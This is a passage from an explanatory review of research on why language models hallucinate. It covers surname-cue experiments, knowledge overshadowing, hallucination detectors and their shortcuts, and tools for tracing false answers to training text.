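P(attribute matches the surname) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*

The surname gives no information about the person at ρ = 0 and fully determines the answer at ρ = 1. Everything the training text states about the invented people is true, so the model can't be copying a false statement from it.

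The models had the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Their pretraining data contained 50 differently worded descriptions of each of the first 10,000 people and did not mention the second 10,000. Fine-tuning then taught the models to answer questions, using 30 question-and-answer pairs for each of the first 5,000 people.

To test whether detectors could catch made-up answers, Wang and colleagues took 2,000 people from the pretraining text and created a double of each by changing the middle name. They then asked the model where each person and each double was born. The doubles do not exist, so any birthplace the model gave for one counted as a hallucination. The detectors used the model's uncertainty about its words, its attention patterns or its internal activations. Some separated the two groups well at ρ = 0, but most did badly at ρ = 0.9. As ρ increased, the answers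 about the doubles increasingly matched the surname's usual birthplace.

That is direct evidence that a link in the training text can cause a model to base its answers on surnames. The doubles are an odd test, since a model might treat a changed middle name as a misprint and answer about the original person. But that could happen at any value of ρ, so it doesn't explain why detection got worse as ρ rose.

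A second experiment avoided the problem by using entirely new people. Wang and colleagues continued pretraining the language model SmolLM2-1.7B on ordinary web text mixed with the invented biographies, which another language model had first rewritten in more natural prose. The detectors again did badly when ρ was high.

The cue can also be the wording of a question rather than a name. In a further test, the researchers linked wording to subject during fine-tuning, so that questions about a person's profession tended to follow one fixed template. A detector based on how predictable the answer's words were had an AUROC of almost 1.0 without this link, but its AUROC fell sharply as the link grew stronger.

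### Training the model to say "I don't know"

Wang and colleagues also tried to teach the models to admit ignorance by adding questions about strangers to the fine-tuning data, with "I don't know" as the answer. The strangers' names came from the same distribution as the known people's, so the models couldn't recognise a stranger by an unusual name.

The researchers then measured how often the models correctly answered questions on 5,000 known people and how often they said "I don't know" to questions on 5,000 other strangers. Both rates fell as ρ rose. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

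Wang and colleagues conclude that the surname cue suppresses the retrieval of knowledge, but their more detailed results for a mid-sized model suggest that the stronger cue made it worse at distinguishing known people from strangers. The model gave almost no wrong answers about known people. Nearly all of its lost accuracy came from saying "I don't know" about people in its training data, and it also made up answers about some strangers. Testing the model on the same questions before it learned to refuse would help show whether it still had the knowledge.

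Refusals also did not carry over from one attribute to another. A model that had learned to answer "I don't know" when asked for a stranger's birthplace would still make up the stranger's employer.

### When a calibrated guess sounds like a remembered fact

A simple illustration, with numbers that are not from the experiment, shows what the model has to gain from the surname. Suppose there are 100 possible birthplaces and ρ is 0.9. Someone who guesses by surname is right with probability

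0.9 + 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.901

or 90.1% of the time. Out of 10,000 people, about 9,010 fit the surname rule and 990 are exceptions.

A surname cue changes how much the model can lower its training loss by memorising one person's birthplace. Without the cue, the model would give each birthplace a probability of 1/100, for a loss of −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6, which memorising the answer would remove. With the cue, the loss for a person who fits the rule is only −ln 0.901 ≈ 0.1, so memorising that person's birthplace lowers it very little. For an exception, the loss is −ln 0.001 ≈ 6.9, so memorising lowers it by more than it would without the cue.

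A model could therefore memorise the 990 exceptions and use the surname for everyone else, including strangers. It would be right about everyone in the training text but store nothing that distinguished most of them from strangers. This could explain why the detectors and the refusals got worse together. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they could by scoring the exceptions separately. If it is right, detectors should still work on the people the model had to memorise.

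If the model is 90% confident about a stranger's birthplace, its confidence is almost perfectly calibrated, and nobody could predict the birthplace better from the surname alone. The model will still be wrong about nearly one stranger in ten, and neither it nor a detector that reads its confidence can identify which answers are wrong.

A model can reasonably infer a birthplace from a surname, but saying "She was born in Rome" on that basis alone is misleading, because the reader will assume the model learned this about her. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) distinguishes exact recall from heuristics, such as inferring a fact from a person's name, and from guesswork, though all three can produce the same sentence.

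The models in the surname experiment had no way to mark an answer as a guess, since their training data contained only plain answers and "I don't know". An answer like "Probably Rome, judging by the surname" would have been honest and useful. *It's All Training* (2026) describes training data meant to teach this kind of hedging through reasoning that includes explicit markers of certainty. A model trained on it might learn to give the right century instead of a precise but wrong date.

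The training text did give birthplaces for the 990 exceptions, so a model that answers by surname for one of them has failed to use information from its training. The error about the Argentine-born chemist is of this kind, but such errors seem to have been rare in the surname experiment, at least in the mid-sized model after refusal training. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about confident guesses than about known-fact errors.

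### A theorem about confident guesses

Wang and colleagues also prove a related result for kernel regression, a method that predicts the value at a new point from labelled points, giving more weight to similar ones. Each fact is a point on a sphere, labelled +1 or −1. In one region, which stands for people with informative surnames, a point's position nearly determines its label, since 99% of the labels are +1 in one half of the region and 99% are −1 in the other half. In the rest of the sphere, the labels are random with equal odds, so a model can only memorise them.

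The model's output *f*(*x*) is a number, and its distance from zero serves as the model's confidence. A detector flags an answer as a hallucination if the confidence is below a fixed threshold. The average label in the informative region is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in one half and −0.98 in the other. The theorem shows that for nearly all new points there, on average over training sets,

|*f*(*x*)| ≥ 0.98 − *U*

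where *U* shrinks towards zero as the training data grow. With enough data, a detector with any threshold below 0.98 will therefore accept the model's guesses about points it has never seen.

This holds even if the model has memorised every training label exactly. A model that only memorised would be easy to check, because it would output zero for almost every new point, but it would have learned nothing general. The theorem formalises the conflict between learning the surname rule and showing low confidence about people who weren't in the training data.

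The result is about answers the model has not memorised rather than false answers, because the guesses it counts as hallucinations are right 99% of the time. It does not cover thresholds between 0.98 and 1, where a detector could in principle still separate memorised labels, whose outputs are exactly 1 or −1, from new points near 0.98. It also applies to neural networks only in the idealised case where the network is extremely wide and training hardly changes its internal features. Real language models learn their features during training, and they write text instead of producing a single number.

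### The check on real models

Surname cues also exist outside controlled experiments. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) cites a comparison in which large language models predicted nationality from names much better than earlier neural networks, because of what they had learned in pretraining. But researchers cannot set ρ for a model that is already trained, so Wang and colleagues needed a substitute for it when they studied GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models.

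They used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and asked each one ten times. They took the most common answer, picked out the names and other terms in the question and the answer, and looked up which Wikipedia articles contained them. Their measure was

co-occurrence = articles containing both / articles containing either

As co-occurrence rose, the models reported higher confidence and gave the same answer more consistently. In the two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, the detectors also got worse, and most were barely better than chance on the 20% of questions with the highest co-occurrence.

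For example, one question asks which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model answered "Association for Computing Machinery". The Association for Computing Machinery scores 0.0785 with the term "computer scientist", while the academy scores 0.0099.

This is much weaker evidence than the surname experiment, because the researchers observed the co-occurrence but did not change it. Names that often appear together may also be better known, or come up in easier or harder questions, and any of these differences could affect a model's confidence. A high score also doesn't make an association spurious, and Wikipedia is only a small part of these models' training data.

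The formula also understates links with obscure people. If a scientist appears in five articles and a society in 5,000, the score can't exceed 5/5,000 = 0.001, even if all five articles mention the society. Wang and colleagues assume that the right answer about Adve was probably in the model's training data, because Wikipedia has a page about her. They did not test whether the model could give that answer in another context, so missing knowledge could still explain the error.

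### Common facts that suppress rare ones

Better evidence about errors like the chemist's comes from experiments in which the training text contains the right answer but a more common one competes with it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that studied snowballing, call this effect knowledge overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. When they asked the open model OLMo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists, its list reflected "AI scientists" but not "female", and included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio.

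They compared a few such prompts with OLMo's public training text. For the AI scientists, they counted 431 mentions of the male version and none of the female one. With no mentions, the model may just as easily have never learned the answer as have had it suppressed. When they asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for relativity, the model named Einstein, although the positive version was only about 1.6 times as common as the negative one.

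Their controlled experiments are more informative. They fine-tuned models on invented facts in which prompts shared most of their wording but had different answers, one much more common than the other. In an example from the follow-up paper, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, five descriptions of events are each followed by the question's answer, "Dubai", and a sixth by "Istanbul". If the model then answers "Dubai" for the sixth event, the common answer has displaced the rare one. They measure this with

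relative error rate = share of rare prompts given the common answer / share of common prompts answered correctly

The table shows the results for questions about where events happened, from the 2024 paper.

| Model | 10 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| GPT-J-6B | 28.8% | 40.2% | 52.4% | 76.0% |
| Pythia-410M | 30.4% | 33.6% | 42.6% | 60.0% |

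The researchers set the imbalance themselves, so these results show that it can cause a model to answer a question wrongly even when the right answer was in its training data. They don't show that the model had learned the right answer, because a model that never memorised "Istanbul" would also say "Dubai".

### The law and its three variables

In the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sentences made of random tokens, so that they could vary one property at a time. They report that the relative error rate *R* rises with the logarithm of three quantities:

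*R* = α log(*P*/*P*₀), *R* = β log(*L*/*L*₀), *R* = γ log(*S*/*S*₀)

*P* is the number of common examples for each rare one. *L* is the length of the prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the rare fact. *S* is the number of parameters in the model. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data, and each equation applies when the other two quantities are held fixed.

Under a logarithmic law, each doubling of the ratio adds the same amount to the error rate, so going from 5 to 10 common examples per rare one should raise it as much as going from 50 to 100. The results for Llama-2-7B in the table fit this fairly well, with each doubling adding about seven percentage points. The law must fail at high enough ratios, because the error rate can't exceed 100%. On random tokens, the same model reached 100% at a ratio of 100 to 1.

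Because of the length effect, a model can easily miss a single distinguishing word in a long prompt. When a short question said that the cat placed in Schrödinger's box was dead, GPT-4o correctly gave it a 0% chance of being alive. It answered 50% when the word "dead" appeared within a longer description of the usual experiment.

Zhang and colleagues used the equations fitted to random tokens to predict error rates for models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate, which would be four percentage points if the actual rate were 50%. That is impressive for such different material, though the fine-tuning data had the same artificial structure of common and rare answers.

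The evidence about model size is less convincing. GPT-J is more than ten times as large as Pythia-410M, but in the table it made slightly fewer errors at 10 to 1 and more at the other ratios. In the 2024 experiments on random tokens, the one-billion-parameter Pythia had the lowest error rate of its family at 10 to 1 and the highest at 100 to 1.

### Amplifying the neglected word

If a model is ignoring a word in the prompt, removing that word should hardly change its predictions. Zhang and colleagues use this to correct errors while the model is answering, without retraining it. Their method, CoDA, masks the words of the prompt one at a time and compares the model's predictions with and without each one. Once it has found a neglected word, it scores each plausible next token *y* by

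score(*y*) = log p(*y* | full prompt) − log p(*y* | prompt without the neglected word)

Suppose someone asks for a famous African researcher in machine learning, and the model gives Bengio a probability of 30% with the word "African" and 32% without it. Suppose it also gives an African researcher 5% with the word and 1% without. Bengio's score is log(0.30/0.32) ≈ −0.06 and the other researcher's is log(0.05/0.01) ≈ 1.6, so the model now names the African researcher.

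The next table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers from Llama-2-7B-chat with CoDA and with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token.

| Test | Greedy decoding | CoDA | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing a proverb with an unusual word | 28.8 | 41.9 | 13.1 |
| History of science questions | 33.4 | 38.9 | 5.5 |
| Answering from an altered document | 8.5 | 26.8 | 18.3 |
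| Dates of invented events | 41.4 | 65.0 | 23.6 |
| Random-token facts | 20.8 | 46.8 | 26.0 |

The largest gain in the study was 27.9 points, for Mistral-7B on the random-token facts. The gains are substantial for a method that needs no training, and CoDA did about as well as greedy decoding on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. But the model still got more than half the answers wrong on four of the five tests in the table, and running it again for each masked word takes extra computation.

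Some of the tests also measure whether the model follows the prompt rather than whether its answer is true. They mark the model right for repeating a name substituted into the altered documents, even though that answer is false in the real world. CoDA might help with the chemist if the model was neglecting a detail in the request that identified her, but it can't help with a stranger, because the model has no knowledge to amplify.

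### Overshadowing during training

Most of these experiments tested models after training. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on similar random-token facts and tested them after every pass through the data. The relative error rate often climbed to nearly 100% early in training and eventually fell to zero. Larger models began making these errors sooner but also stopped sooner.

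This qualifies the law, because if errors appear and then disappear, whether a larger model looks worse or better than a smaller one may depend on when someone tests it. Zhang and colleagues say they trained their models to convergence, which is hard to reconcile with a complete recovery unless the two groups' training differed in some important way.

Huang and colleagues use the training loss to explain the rise and fall. At first, most of the loss comes from the common facts, so training mainly improves the model's predictions of those. Once the model has learned them, the rare facts make up a growing share of the loss, and training begins to correct the model's errors on them. Larger datasets slowed the recovery because they contained more rare facts to learn.

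They also looked for the circuit responsible, the small set of connections in the model that matters most for the answer. Its important parts were attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Heads that focused on the distinguishing token appeared in the circuit as errors decreased, and some of them dropped out when errors increased. In one model, a head in layer 5 passed on information from the distinguishing token at the point where the right answer overtook the common one.

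When Huang and colleagues kept only the most useful connections in a fine-tuned model of 410 million parameters, it correctly answered a prompt it had been getting wrong. This supports the proposed mechanism, but they report no overall success rate, so the method is not yet a general remedy.

### From small corpora to the web

Small experiments can sometimes predict what happens in larger models. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 163 million parameters on web text mixed with artificial comparisons, such as which of two countries is larger. Early in training, the models chose whichever country they had seen more often. This cue favours France over Brazil, although Brazil is about 15 times as large.

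When the researchers then changed the web text so that countries appeared about equally often, this early preference became much weaker. It almost vanished when they did the same to the artificial comparisons. With enough of those comparisons in the data, the models later learned the right answers, sometimes after a phase of choosing by position in the question. Chan and colleagues found the same phases in the same order in OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, though not every phase appeared in every model and task.

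Researchers can learn something about a large model by planting a cue in a small model's training data. The cue's effect may be temporary, but a weaker preference for frequent names lasted to the end of training in the small models, which remained more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent one.

The surname experiment is further from real pretraining. Its models trained from scratch saw only short biographies, and every person appeared equally often. *FictionalQA* (2025) criticises biographies generated from templates as artificial and formulaic, and rewriting them for SmolLM2 only partly addressed this. On the web, some people appear in thousands of documents and others in one, and a surname is one of many cues, along with first names, universities and languages. The finding that larger models do no better covers only models of up to a billion parameters, so it may not hold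 for models hundreds of times larger that also reason before they answer.

Wei and colleagues planted text in much bigger training runs. They trained models of one and eight billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, inserting passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each. The models memorised an inserted text better when it made up a larger share of the corpus, so the same 50 descriptions of each person in the surname experiment would have had much less effect among trillions of words.

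Some of the inserted biographies have names chosen to suit the person's nationality, so they already contain a cue like the surname. Wei and colleagues were studying memorisation, so they did not vary the cue's strength. Their largest corpus is also only a thirtieth of the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3. The *Apertus* team (2025) planted synthetic documents in the full pretraining run of their open model, including made-up personal information repeated 10, 100 or 1,000 times. A similar run could test several groups of invented surnames in one model, each with a different strength of link between surname and birthplace.

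Even a planted-cue experiment would not show how many of a model's ordinary errors come from cues. Researchers choose the strength of the link, ρ, in an experiment, but in web text it differs for every surname and attribute, and nobody has measured most of these links. Planting a surname cue can prove that such a link is enough to produce a false birthplace. Whether a link caused the error about the chemist Rossi depends on what the training data contained about her and about other people with her surname.

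## What confidence scores and internal states can detect

The tests described so far start with an answer that someone suspects or knows is false. A detector estimates whether an answer is false without looking up the right one, so a developer could run it on everything a model writes. In the surname experiment, most detectors did badly once surnames strongly predicted birthplaces. Ordinary models show a similar divide between the errors that detectors catch and those they miss.

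### Two kinds of detector

One family of detectors measures the model's uncertainty. The simplest takes the probability that the model gave to the first token of its answer. Others put the same question to the model several times and check whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, a widely used method of this kind, groups the sampled answers by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ p(*c*) log p(*c*)

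where p(*c*) is the share of the answers in group *c*. If ten answers all mean Rome, H is zero. If five mean Rome and five mean Milan, it is about 0.69.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature* in 2024, presents semantic entropy as a test for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. The paper excludes errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from bad data, as well as systematic failures of generalisation. Stable shortcut errors fall within these exclusions, so semantic entropy was not designed to detect them.

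The other family uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers collect true and false answers, record the activations for each, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained linear probes on three models with seven or eight billion parameters each. On four sets of test questions, the probes had AUROCs between 0.90 and 1.00, while methods based on repeated sampling reached at most 0.54 (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect).

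### Shortcuts in the detectors

Some of that success comes from how researchers build the tests. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors on six datasets. In four of the datasets, including two that Aiersilan used, the prompt contained ready-made true and false answers, which often differed in wording. On one of these four datasets, a score calculated from the wording alone had an AUROC of 0.98. That score used the correct answer, which a working detector would not have, so it is only a rough check.

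The other two datasets are more informative because the models wrote their own answers. On one, the two best probes scored about 0.91, while methods trained without labelled examples scored near chance. On the other, which tests whether answers are faithful to supplied passages, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

The cue-only test can also be applied to detectors. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes a classifier that predicts, without using LLaMA-3-8B, whether that model will answer a question correctly. The classifier was trained on the output of a text encoder that received only the question and, with 22.7 million parameters, was far too small to store most of the answers. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

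The questions themselves contained several cues. LLaMA did better in some subjects than in others, and questions with two options are easier to guess. Some answer keys were also incomplete. One listed only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so other correct answers counted as wrong. A classifier could learn which kinds of question had this problem.

On ParaRel, a dataset of simple facts, a probe on LLaMA's activations scored 0.89 and the question-only classifier scored 0.83. When Seo and colleagues used different subject areas for training and testing, the probe's score fell to 0.70 and the classifier's to 0.58. Much of the probe's original score probably came from recognising the kind of question, though a probe may also do worse on unfamiliar subjects for other reasons. Knowing that a model is weak in history is useful, but it does not show which of the model's answers about history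 are false.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) argues that even a probe that scores well may add no information to a combination of several measures of the model's output. Researchers should therefore compare the probe with that combination.

### Errors that resemble recall

A detector can also pick up a real property of the model's computation instead of whether a statement is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned about the subject. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", and a model that relies on this link may say that he was born there. If the model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston, it may just name a plausible city as her birthplace. Both answers are false, but only the first draws on an association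 the model learned for that person.

LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B were tested on 12,293 prompts made from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The correct answer to each was a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. LLaMA got 3,506 right and 8,787 wrong.

To sort the errors, Cheang and colleagues ran each prompt again and blocked attention from the person's name, so that information about the person could not reach the point where the model predicts the answer. They measured the change in the model's predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

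JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), with *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*)

*P* and *Q* are the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the name, and KL measures how far one set is from the other. The result is zero if blocking the name changes nothing. Errors that scored above the average for correct answers counted as "associated" and the rest as "unassociated".

Of LLaMA's 8,787 errors, 1,406 (16%) were associated. For Mistral, the share was 14%. The share rose steeply with the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. In the least popular of three groups, 1% of LLaMA's answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors, so about one error in 95 was associated. In the most popular group, 14% of its answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so 29% of its errors were associated.

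The table shows how well different detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers, measured by AUROC.

| Detector | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
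| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Agreement between five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The activations suggest why. In LLaMA's later layers, the activations at the last token varied widely among correct answers and just as widely among associated errors, but much less among unassociated errors. When little information about the person reaches the last token, its activations mostly reflect the wording of the prompt, which hardly changes.

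Cheang and colleagues also tried to teach LLaMA to refuse instead of giving a false answer. They trained one version on 1,000 unassociated errors and another on 1,000 associated errors, and added 1,000 correct answers to each set that the model should keep. On new prompts of the kind each version was trained to refuse, the first refused 82% and the second only 33%.

The first version refused 28% of the prompts that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those that LLaMA had originally answered correctly, so its refusals did not distinguish associated errors from correct answers.

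### Where the threshold falls

The 16% figure depends on the threshold, and using the average for correct answers is an arbitrary choice. Many correct answers must also fall below that average, so the same rule would classify them as unassociated. A lower threshold would put more of the same model's errors in the associated group.

Some of the resemblance between associated errors and correct answers also comes from the threshold, which selects errors that depend on the name at least as much as a typical correct answer does. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their results on attention, and point out that disrupting activations at the name or at the last token also affected both groups in similar ways. A more direct test would use correct answers that hardly depend on the name. If detectors flag those as false, they are measuring dependence on the name rather than truth.

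A large change also does not prove that the model had learned anything about the person. A model might guess "Giovanni" as the father of any Rossi, and blocking the surname would change that guess too. Cheang and colleagues did not count how often each wrong answer appears with the subject in the training text, so they have not shown that spurious correlations caused these errors. They left out facts that are easy to guess from surface patterns, such as citizenship. Their four questions did not include birthplace, so the study does not directly test an error like the one about the chemist Rossi.

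### Confident errors about known facts

Unlike Cheang and colleagues, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) checked in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* whether the models knew the right answers, again by requiring six correct answers out of six. They then repeated the questions after one of two prompts, either a child's request for help with a school project or the misspelled story about a weak student. For each error, they measured the model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token, the difference between that probability and the second most probable token's, and semantic entropy.

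The researchers divided certain from uncertain answers at the value that best separated errors from correct answers. Between 10% and 40% of the known-fact errors fell on the certain side, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. The recurrence of the same errors across prompts is more interesting, because any imperfect measure would leave some errors on the certain side. Of the confident errors that Llama made on TriviaQA after either of the two prompts, 27% occurred after both, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

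The overlap suggests that these errors were not random. An answer key that omits a second correct answer could produce the same pattern, so Simhi and colleagues removed 10–45% of the apparent errors as possible rewordings of the right answer.

Instruction tuning made the Mistral model's certainty less informative. About a fifth of the base model's errors on known facts had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's had a probability of at least 0.9. A cutoff chosen for one version would therefore fail on the other.

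*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with more natural prompts, reports that 9–43% of errors on known facts were made with certainty. The paper's probe, trained specifically to catch such errors, improved on general methods by only 1–5%.

### Disturbing the question

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, look for a different sign of error. They call a false answer stubborn if the model gives it confidently and repeats it when sampled again. They hypothesise that a fact learned from many contexts will withstand small disturbances, while a memorised error will not.

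Their method treats the model's answer as if it were correct and works out how training would adjust the last layer to make that answer more probable. This adjustment is the gradient, *g*. The method then adds random noise to the numbers that represent the question and calculates a second gradient, *g*′. The score is

score = ‖*g*‖ × (1 − cos(*g*, *g*′))

It is high when the gradient is large and the noise changes its direction.

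To test the new method, they kept only the questions for which five sampled answers agreed in meaning. Its AUROC was 0.70–0.78 across two Llama models and three sets of questions, compared with 0.58–0.71 for semantic entropy. This selection favours the new method because it removes most of the disagreement that semantic entropy measures. Even so, a simpler version of semantic entropy nearly matched the new method in one of the six comparisons (0.761 against 0.766).

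The theory behind the score is weaker than the results. The proof assumes that the first gradient is zero, but the score is multiplied by the size of that gradient, so every answer would score zero under that assumption. Liew and colleagues also expect false alarms on rare facts, which a model may have to memorise from very few examples.

The training text may include thousands of Italians named Rossi, so by Liew and colleagues' reasoning, an answer based on this surname shortcut should be as robust as a fact, even when it is wrong. They did not test such errors separately.

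### Detectors on Scientist QA

Hu and colleagues tested six detectors on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to their questions about pairs of similar scientists. The three detectors based on activations had AUROCs of 0.57–0.66, and the three based on uncertainty had AUROCs of 0.53–0.58. One activation-based detector, which followed Aiersilan's design, scored 0.65, far below the 0.90 or more that Aiersilan reported on other questions.

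On questions where the model had both facts, the detectors scored between 0.52 and 0.73, and five of the six did slightly better than on the full set. This suggests that errors are not hidden by the model having the facts, since detection should have been hardest on these questions if they were. The format may matter more, because even a blind guess names someone who fits most of the description.

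A checker with access to both scientists' full profiles reached 0.99. Hu and colleagues caution that this is not a fair comparison, because the profiles contain the fact that decides the question. When the checker used only one of its two methods of comparison, the one that considers a single candidate, it scored 0.81. In practice, looking up the facts helps much more than choosing a better detector.

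### Telling error from ignorance

These results seem to conflict with the WACK study, in which Simhi and colleagues used a model's activations to partly distinguish the causes of its errors. They trained a linear classifier to sort answers into three equally large groups: correct answers, known-fact errors, and errors from ignorance. The classifier was right about 50% of the time after most of the prompts and 60–70% after the prompt with three wrong answers, compared with 33% for guessing.

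Much of this accuracy could come from recognising ignorance. Suppose a classifier identified every error from ignorance but chose at random between the other two groups. Its accuracy would be

(1 + ½ + ½) / 3 ≈ 67%

A score of 50–70% is therefore compatible with the claim that activations mainly show whether a model is drawing on something it learned.

Activations also contain some information about known-fact errors. Other classifiers in the WACK study, which only separated these errors from correct answers, beat chance. A classifier trained on one prompt and tested on another lost about five percentage points on average, so it had not simply learned the prompt's wording. The training data had to include the model's own mistakes, since classifiers trained on false answers made up by another procedure always did worse.

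Some of these classifiers worked on activations from the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The warning from Seo and colleagues applies here, since such a classifier might only be recognising the kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. This risk is smaller than usual because the model had answered all of these questions correctly six times.

Simhi and colleagues tested the distinction more directly in *HACK* by changing the model's activations. They calculated the average difference between the activations for correct answers and for errors, and added it while the model was answering. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13–21% of known-fact errors but 5–7% of errors from ignorance. Adjusting activations cannot supply a missing fact, so the gap supports the view that the two kinds of error differ inside the model.

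Simhi and colleagues divide errors by whether the model knew the right answer, while Cheang and colleagues divide them by whether the wrong answer depended on the person's name. A model may know who someone's father is and still make a random slip, or it may have a strong association with a famous person but never have learned the fact. Both sets of results suggest that activations indicate fairly clearly when a model doesn't know the answer, but much less clearly when its answer is wrong.

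### What a score lets an investigator infer

How much a detector's score should change an investigator's mind depends on the kind of error. Of every 100 answers that LLaMA gave about the most popular people, about 52 were correct, 34 were unassociated errors and 14 were associated ones. At a middle setting, a detector trained on unassociated errors flagged 86.7% of them and 7.5% of the correct answers. One trained on associated errors flagged 60.1% of them and 32.1% of the correct answers. Combining these figures gives the following probabilities that an answer is false:

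| Correct answers mixed with | Before the test | If flagged | If not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated errors | 40% | 88% | 9% |
| Associated errors | 21% | 34% | 14% |

These results are approximate because the detection rates are for people of all levels of popularity, but the difference between the detectors is large. An answer flagged by the first detector is almost certainly false, while one flagged by the second is still more likely to be true than false.

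When a detector rates an answer as highly suspicious, the model most likely knew little about the subject or its recall was unstable. The next step is to test whether it had the knowledge. A high score doesn't rule out a shortcut cue, because a cue can determine what a model makes up when it lacks the knowledge, as the digits in a link did for GPT-4o.

A low score shows that the answer resembles those the model usually gets right. The model may know the fact, but it may also be repeating a misconception or following a strong association. The investigator should compare the score only with the same model's scores on similar questions, because instruction tuning and subject can both shift the scale.

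If the phrase "Italian-born" in the chemist's biography gets a low score, the investigator still has to check the claim against a reliable source and, if it is false, repeat the request without her surname. A detector cannot show whether the model inferred the birthplace from her surname or learned it from a mistaken biography.

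## Tracing false answers to the training text

The model's false claim that the chemist Rossi was born in Italy could come from a mistaken web page about her or from text about other people with her surname. Investigators can look for either source in the training text by searching for the words of the false answer, counting how often a suspected cue appears with that answer, or estimating how much each document changed the model's output. These methods require access to the text, so much of the research uses the open OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

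### Searching for the words of an answer

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a model's reply with all of the model's training data, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool uses an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. It takes about 4.5 seconds to process an average reply.

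The tool finds the longest passages in the reply that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps those that are long or contain rare words, about 23 for a reply of 450 tokens, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then highlights these passages in the reply and shows extracts from the documents beside it. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool returned pages with the same wording. If a sentence were false, a page like this would suggest that the model had imitated a falsehood in its training data. But Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output and is not evidence that the statement is true.

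The developer Simon Willison quotes an announcement that the tool also works with the newer Olmo 3 models.

An exact search misses anything worded differently. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that a curly quotation mark or a moved line break can hide a copy, so a count of exact matches is only a minimum. A count of zero may mean that the index was offline. Code has the same problem, because renaming a variable breaks up the matching passage. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that after such changes, OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source of a longer piece of code first.

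*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds and can find passages with similar, extra or missing words. But words used in similar ways can have opposite implications. The method gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of about 0.62, so a search for "Italian-born chemist" might also return "Argentine-born chemist", and someone has to read the results.

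*LMEnt* (2025) instead indexes Wikipedia by the person or thing a passage mentions. Such an index would find passages that call the chemist "she", and it would separate her from other people named Rossi.

### What HALoGEN found

The fullest early attempt to trace false statements to training text came in January 2025. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, collected about 150,000 replies from 14 models to 10,923 prompts. For some of the false claims, they searched pretraining corpora and sorted the errors into three types:

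- Type A: the corpus contained the correct fact.
- Type B: the corpus contained the false claim, or a claim that becomes false out of context.
- Type C: the corpus contained neither.

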